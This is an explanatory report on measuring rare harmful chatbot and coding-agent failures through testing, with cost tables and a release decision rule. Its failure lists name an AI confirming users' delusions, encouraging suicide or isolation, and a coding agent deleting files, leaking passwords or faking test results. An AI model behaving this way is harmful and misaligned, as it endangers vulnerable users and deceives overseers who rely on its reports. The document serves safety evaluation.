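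Real use can also show whether the tests before release were useful. OpenAI measured how much its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies, both in tests of difficult conversations and in real use. The table compares the two reductions, with the August version as the baseline.

| Topic | Undesirable replies in tests, before and after | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real use |
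|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of change every time, but they overstated the improvement on two of the three topics. A developer that knows how far its tests usually differ from real use can correct for the difference next time. However, the two sets of results may agree partly because OpenAI judged both sets of replies by its own definitions of good behaviour. Clinicians who rated replies on these topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

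Finding individual people in danger is harder than estimating a rate. Suppose a system catches 90% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 8 million wrongly. If each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

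A warning also has to lead to action. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools flag many of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, yet the conversation ran for three weeks. OpenAI later introduced alerts to parents when its systems and trained reviewers find signs that a teenager may be at serious risk of self-harm. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these alerts had failed. Developers should test the whole chain, from the message to the person who is supposed to respond, the same way they test the model.

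### Harms that leave no trace in a chat

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her conversations contained a warning, but a developer's monitoring could not record her death, which happened outside the chat. Her parents and doctors could know that she had died without knowing what she had written.

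A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot, gone into hospital or died, and the developer can't tell which from the silence alone. If it counts only the people who keep writing, its figures will leave out some of those who were harmed most, just as a clinical trial's figures do when its sickest participants drop out. Lost sleep and broken friendships may not appear in the chat unless the user mentions them.

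Developers could ask a random sample of users for permission to contact them every few months and check their health records, even after they stop using the product. They would also need to follow people who use a competitor's chatbot or none for comparison, because some people become ill anyway. A simple way for families and doctors to report suspected harm would help reveal new kinds of problems, but not how common they are. Voluntary reports miss most serious drug reactions even though doctors know which drugs they have prescribed, and doctors may not know that a patient spends the night talking to a chatbot.

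### Limiting use where evidence is missing

A developer that has not tested long use can prevent it instead, as Microsoft did when it capped the length of Bing conversations in February 2023. For example, a developer that has tested a model only to turn 100 can cap conversations at 100 turns, so that users never reach the untested turns.

Such a limit can cause little interruption. Restarting the Patriot battery at Dhahran would have taken about a minute and reset its clock. An agent's developer could similarly require a fresh start, or a person's approval, after a set number of actions, and choose that number based on the longest runs it has tested.

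The developer can raise a cap on conversation length as evidence arrives. It might give a random half of volunteers a limit of 200 turns and keep the other half at 100. It could then measure the hazard past turn 100 in the conversations that continue that far, and compare the two halves to see whether the extra length affects people. Setting the limit at random avoids much of the usual difficulty of studying heavy users, although volunteers would still choose whether to use all of it.

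A user can get around a cap on single conversations by opening a new one, and a memory feature may carry much of the old one over. Many conversations in the harmed users' logs were too short for any reasonable cap to have stopped them. A daily limit would cover repeated visits, but it would also stop someone coding for ten hours without any problem. In the worst case, a cap could cut off a suicidal person while they are asking for help, so the software should offer a way to reach a human before it ends the conversation.

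If a teenager agrees to link accounts with a parent, OpenAI lets the parent set "quiet hours" when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. This could protect sleep, which a cap on turns may not. For other users, OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and California's SB 243 requires such reminders for minors using companion chatbots. A reminder is a much weaker substitute for evidence than a cap, because the user can ignore it. Brooks kept going despite his own repeated doubts, so a suggestion to take a break probably would not have stopped him. A developer can test reminders by showing them to a random half of users and comparing how long each half continues.

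### Who bears the risk

There is a strong case for learning about some failures through release. OpenAI argues that it cannot predict every problem and that real use helps it find the subtle ones. A year before the GPT-4o update, it had not seen people use ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice, so tests based on the previous year's use would have given that too little weight. Some harms are also so rare that measuring them takes millions of users, which only a released model has. Delaying a release also has drawbacks, especially if the new version is safer than the one it would replace.

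The objection is that users bear the risk without having agreed to it. People who received the GPT-4o update in April 2025 did not know that their use would reveal its faults. Participants in a drug trial learn about the risks, can refuse, and have doctors monitoring them. Most chatbot users have none of these protections, and the first to be harmed gain nothing from the improvements that follow. Some users are already vulnerable, and someone who is becoming manic may not be able to judge the risk even if the company explains it.

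OpenAI plans an "alpha" phase in which interested users try some models before release, which answers part of this objection. Phang and colleagues' view that people should choose whether to join experiments on their emotional wellbeing also supports testing with volunteers. But volunteers differ from other users, so the model eventually has to reach people who never volunteered. The company can at least tell them what it has not tested, let them stay on the old version for a while, and avoid giving the new one first to those most likely to be hurt.

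It also matters whether the developer could have found the failure earlier. Before release, no developer could be expected to find a harm that affects one user in a million, but it is much harder to justify leaving users to discover one that a few hundred simulated conversations of 200 turns would have revealed in a couple of days.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to collect the evidence it needs about long use before release. Afterwards, it cannot see how people use the copies, limit the length of their conversations or take the model back.

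## A worked testing plan with numbers

This plan is for a hypothetical general chatbot with 100 million weekly users, whose developer wants to replace its current model. A real developer would substitute its own numbers for those labelled as assumptions.

### Failures and tolerable rates

The developer first lists the failures it will count and sets the highest rate it would accept for each. AI companies don't always state these limits as numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for this because the framework refers to "severe harm" without defining it or giving a probability.

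The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets limits on how often failures may occur, based on their severity. The limits are about one per 1,000 flight hours for minor failures, one per 100,000 for major ones, one per 10 million for hazardous ones and one per billion for catastrophic ones.

The table does the same for the chatbot. The tolerable rates are assumptions, and the numbers of users at risk are based on the assumption that OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for ChatGPT also hold for this chatbot.

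| Severity and failure | Tolerable rate per user-week (assumed) | People affected a week at that rate | Users at risk each week (assumed) | Tolerable rate among them | Trials needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: encourages an emotionally reliant user to avoid friends | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 150,000 | 0.67% | 450 |
| Severe: confirms the delusion of a user with signs of psychosis or mania | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 70,000 | 0.14% | 2,100 |
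| Very severe: encourages a user who is planning suicide | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 150,000 | 0.0067% | 45,000 |
| Catastrophic: gives usable help with a weapon of mass destruction | None that tests could confirm | – | Unknown | – | – |

For the severe failure, testing only with users at risk cuts the number of trials from 3 million to 2,100.

The developer needs other evidence for the catastrophic failure. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as showing that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, and it does not allow any single fault to cause one. The equivalent for a chatbot would be several safeguards, each tested by expert attackers.

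The rest of the plan follows the second row, the confirmed delusion. The other failures need their own simulated users but the same steps.

The developer also has to decide which replies count. In *TAF-MED* (2026), users told chatbots that they intended to treat themselves, and 71.6% of 4,000 conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third one. A tester who scored only the last reply would have passed those 495, even though the user had already received unsafe advice. In this plan, a trial fails if it contains one confirmed delusion at any point.

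### The unit and the length bands

One trial is one user's week with the chatbot, because a delusion can build up over many replies and several conversations. The developer sorts these weeks into three bands. All the numbers in this table are assumptions.

| Band | Use in the week | Share of all users | Vulnerable users in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 messages (10 turns) in one conversation | 95% | 56,000 |
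| Long | 400 messages (200 turns) in one conversation | 4.9% | 12,600 |
| Very long | 4,000 messages (2,000 turns) in ten conversations, with memory on | 0.1% | 1,400 |

Heavy users are the top 5% by number of messages. The bands imply an average of about 21 turns per user per week, compared with about 26 for ChatGPT in July 2025. The very long week has slightly more exchanges than Allan Brooks's average week, which had about 1,700. The table also assumes vulnerable users are more common among heavy users than among light ones.

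A real plan would need more bands, especially between 20 and 400 messages. Even the conversations in the shortest band should have more than one turn, because safety began to fall around the model's second reply in the conversations that Salmani and Lewis simulated.

### What length costs

Before generating each message, a model has to process all the earlier ones. If every message has 250 tokens (an assumption), a conversation of M messages requires this much reading by the chatbot and the simulated user together:

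250 × M(M − 1) / 2

A 20-message conversation requires reading 47,500 tokens, and a 400-message conversation requires reading about 20 million. The longer conversation has 20 times as many messages but requires 420 times as much reading, so 100 long tests require roughly as much reading as 42,000 short ones.

In this plan, the number of tokens a test uses grows with the square of its length, so longer tests find more failures per token only if the cumulative risk of failure grows faster than that. If the risk only doubles when length doubles, a test twice as long finds twice as many failures but uses four times the tokens.

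Caching changes this considerably. The company running the model stores the part of the conversation that the model has already processed, and charges much less to use it again. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists these prices per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026:

- $4 for new input
- $5 for input that the system also stores for five minutes
- $0.20 for reading stored input again
- $20 for output

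If the chatbot and the simulated user both cost this much, a 20-message conversation costs $0.29 without caching and a 400-message one costs $81.80. Caching lowers these costs to $0.15 and $6.95, so the long conversation costs 45 times as much as the short one instead of 282 times.

The next table applies these costs to the three hazards worked out earlier. If the hazard is constant or rising, 0.01% of 20-message conversations fail.

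| Hazard | Failures found per billion tokens, short tests | Long tests | Failures found per $1,000 with caching, short tests | Long tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Rising in proportion to length | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 5.6 |
| Zero until message 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.9 |

When the hazard rises in proportion to length, cumulative risk grows with roughly the square of length, so long and short tests find almost the same number of failures per token. With caching, long tests find nearly nine times as many failures for the same money. Short tests are still better value if the hazard is constant, but the developer can't know that without running some long tests.

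The break-even point depends on the price of reading stored text, which is a twentieth of the normal input price for Opus 5.5. At the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that fraction is a tenth, and a long test costs 67 times as much as a short one. For Claude Fable 5.2, it is a fortieth, and a long test costs 33 times as much. A developer testing its own model pays for computing rather than paying list prices, so its costs are probably lower.

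### Three levels of testing

The simplest plan is to divide the 2,100 trials in proportion to the number of vulnerable users at each length of use, which gives 1,680 short trials, 378 long and 42 very long. If none failed, the developer could be 95% confident that the model confirms the delusions of no more than 100 people a week. But all 100 could be among the 1,400 vulnerable users with the heaviest use, because 42 very long trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

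The developer should therefore set a limit for each band before dividing the budget. The limits below are assumptions. The European Medicines Agency's text of E1 likewise lists "practical considerations" alongside statistics and past experience.

| Level | Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Vulnerable users affected a week at that rate | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
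|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (20 messages) | 10,000 | 0.03% | 17 | $2,900 | $1,500 |
| Long (400 messages) | 1,500 | 0.2% | 25 | $123,000 | $10,400 |
| Very long (4,000 messages in ten conversations) | 300 | 1% | 14 | $245,000 | $20,800 |

With caching, all 11,800 trials cost about $33,000. Testing twenty failures separately at this scale would cost about $650,000. A company with 100 million weekly users can afford that, so cost is a weak excuse for leaving out long tests.

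Checking the results is more of a constraint. A judge model could read a finished 400-message transcript once for about $0.40. A person would need around five hours to read the same 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. The two longer levels contain 4,500 such transcripts, so people can check only a sample.

The bounds also assume that trials are independent. If the developer writes only 50 user profiles and runs each one 30 times, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same profile, the 1,500 long trials provide about as much information as 385 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.8% instead of 0.2%. With 500 profiles run three times each, it is 0.24%, so adding profiles lowers the bound more than rerunning existing ones.

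### Choosing a method for each level

For the short level, the developer can use real conversations with the current model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT, with the conversation before each one, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the count of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with what happened after release.

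Across three GPT-5 models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts did so in seven. The new models also showed about as little suspicion of being tested as they did in real use. But for GPT-5.4, the largest error was 21-fold, and the forecasts overall were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same.

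At the rate OpenAI estimated, a million replays of randomly chosen messages would include only about 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The developer should search its records for more such messages and add simulated users to the test.

For the long level, the developer needs complete simulated conversations, because a replay tests only the next reply. OpenAI has begun to simulate extended conversations about mental health. Replays are still a useful supplement, because the developer can check many late points for the price of one full conversation. One reply after 399 messages costs about $0.40, or $0.20 with Anthropic's discount for work that can wait.

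Some failures are too rare to show up in 1,500 conversations. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that reliably estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million ordinary samples. Their method pauses replies partway through, copies those that seem to be heading for a failure and drops some of the others. Each copy then counts for less, so the estimate is still correct on average.

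This method has been tested on single replies, but a developer could try it on conversations. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations look worrying at message 200. The developer continues five copies of each, counting each copy as a fifth of a conversation, and a random 50 of the other 90, counting each as 1.8 conversations. If 10 of the copies fail and no other conversation does, the estimated failure rate is 2%. A poor guess about which conversations are worrying makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Copies of the same conversation share a history, so the developer can't treat them as independent trials.

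For the very long level, each simulated user has ten conversations with memory on, dated across one week.

The developer should also follow real people for at least four weeks, for example 300 volunteers (an assumed number) who already use the chatbot heavily. The volunteers can start on the current model.

### The release decision

The developer should write down its decision rule before testing starts. Blocking the release after any failure would often block a good model. If each of a model's three true failure rates were a tenth of its limit, the model would still have a 59% chance of at least one failure in the 11,800 trials.

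Allowing up to two failures at each level reduces that risk to 8%. To keep the same limits, the developer needs 2.1 times as many trials: 21,000 short, 3,150 long and 630 very long. With caching, they cost about $69,000. The rule could then be:

1. If testers confirm a catastrophic failure, don't release the model, whatever the other results are.
2. If every level has two failures or fewer, begin a staged release.
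3. If only the very long level has more than two, release the model in stages with memory off and a limit on weekly use, then remove the restrictions once a corrected version passes.
4. In any other case, correct the model and test it again with new conversations.

The last rule needs a cap on repeated attempts. At each level, a model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer repeated the test five times without improving the model, the chance of passing at least once would be 23%.

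### When to test more

These numbers suit a general chatbot. Several features would justify larger ones.

A companion chatbot encourages long and frequent use. If 20% of its vulnerable users were in the very long band instead of 2%, that band would contain 14,000 people. A 1% failure rate would affect 140 of them a week, which is more than the plan allows for all users together. The developer would need 3,000 very long trials without a failure to bring the estimate back down to 14 people a week.

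For minors, the developer might accept only a tenth of the adult failure rate, which requires ten times as many trials. The long level alone would then need 15,000 conversations and cost about $104,000 with caching. Minors may also use a different version of the product. When OpenAI announced its parental controls, it planned to apply separate behaviour rules to teenagers by default and to let parents turn off memory. Results from adult accounts would be weak evidence of how such a version behaves.

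Persistent memory reduces the number of independent trials, because conversations with the same user affect one another. The stored notes can also be wrong. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. An error in a note could affect every later conversation that uses it, so the developer should test the notes as well as the replies.

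### The same plan for a coding agent

For a coding agent, one trial is one run, and its length is the number of actions the agent takes. Failures might include deleting files the user wanted to keep, sending passwords to outsiders and faking test results. The counterpart of a vulnerable user is a run in which the agent has both a reason and the access needed to do one of these things.

Cost grows differently too, because context compaction limits how much text the agent reads before each action. Assume that each action adds 1,000 tokens, 200 of them written by the agent, and that the software summarises the context at 200,000 tokens. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, with caching, the three levels would cost:

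| Run | Summaries | Cost per run | Trials (assumed) | Highest failure rate still possible | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 actions | 0 | $0.88 | 10,000 | 0.03% | $8,800 |
| 1,000 actions | About 5 | $38 | 1,500 | 0.2% | $57,000 |
| 10,000 actions | About 50 | $380 | 300 | 1% | $114,000 |

After the first few summaries, the cost of a run grows roughly in proportion to its length, so longer runs are the better use of the testing budget whenever the hazard keeps rising, even slowly. At ten seconds per action, the longest runs would take about 28 hours, and the developer could run many at once.

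Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies that each take on part of the job. Because the subagents may all follow the same mistaken instruction from the lead agent, a run with 1,000 of them counts as one trial, not 1,000.

Replaying real work is harder for agents, because files and websites may have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from unrealistic conditions in the replay, including tools that behaved differently. They had some success with simulated tools, but a developer should also run the longest tests in a working copy of the real environment.

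### Signs of a poor plan

A regulator or outside reviewer can look for these problems in a developer's plan:

- It counts turns as trials. Schessl calculates that a conversation with 500 pairs of turns may provide only about 15 independent observations. To calculate margins of error, the developer should resample whole conversations, not single turns.
- It reports one average for all lengths. In the example, a 5% failure rate in the very long band would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average for vulnerable users. The average could stay below the 0.14% limit while the chatbot failed one in 20 of the heaviest vulnerable users.
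- It has no very long trials and relies on a forecast instead. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues usually overestimates risk, but can underestimate it when the test set lacks a rare kind of use with a high failure rate.
- It gives the length of the longest test but not how many trials reached that length.
- It scores only the first or last reply, or stops each conversation before the model can recover.
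- Its simulated users never give the model a reason to fail.
- It sets the tolerable rates after the results are in, or describes them only in words.
- It does not include a comparison between the forecast failure rates and the rates after release, so nobody will learn whether the tests were any good.
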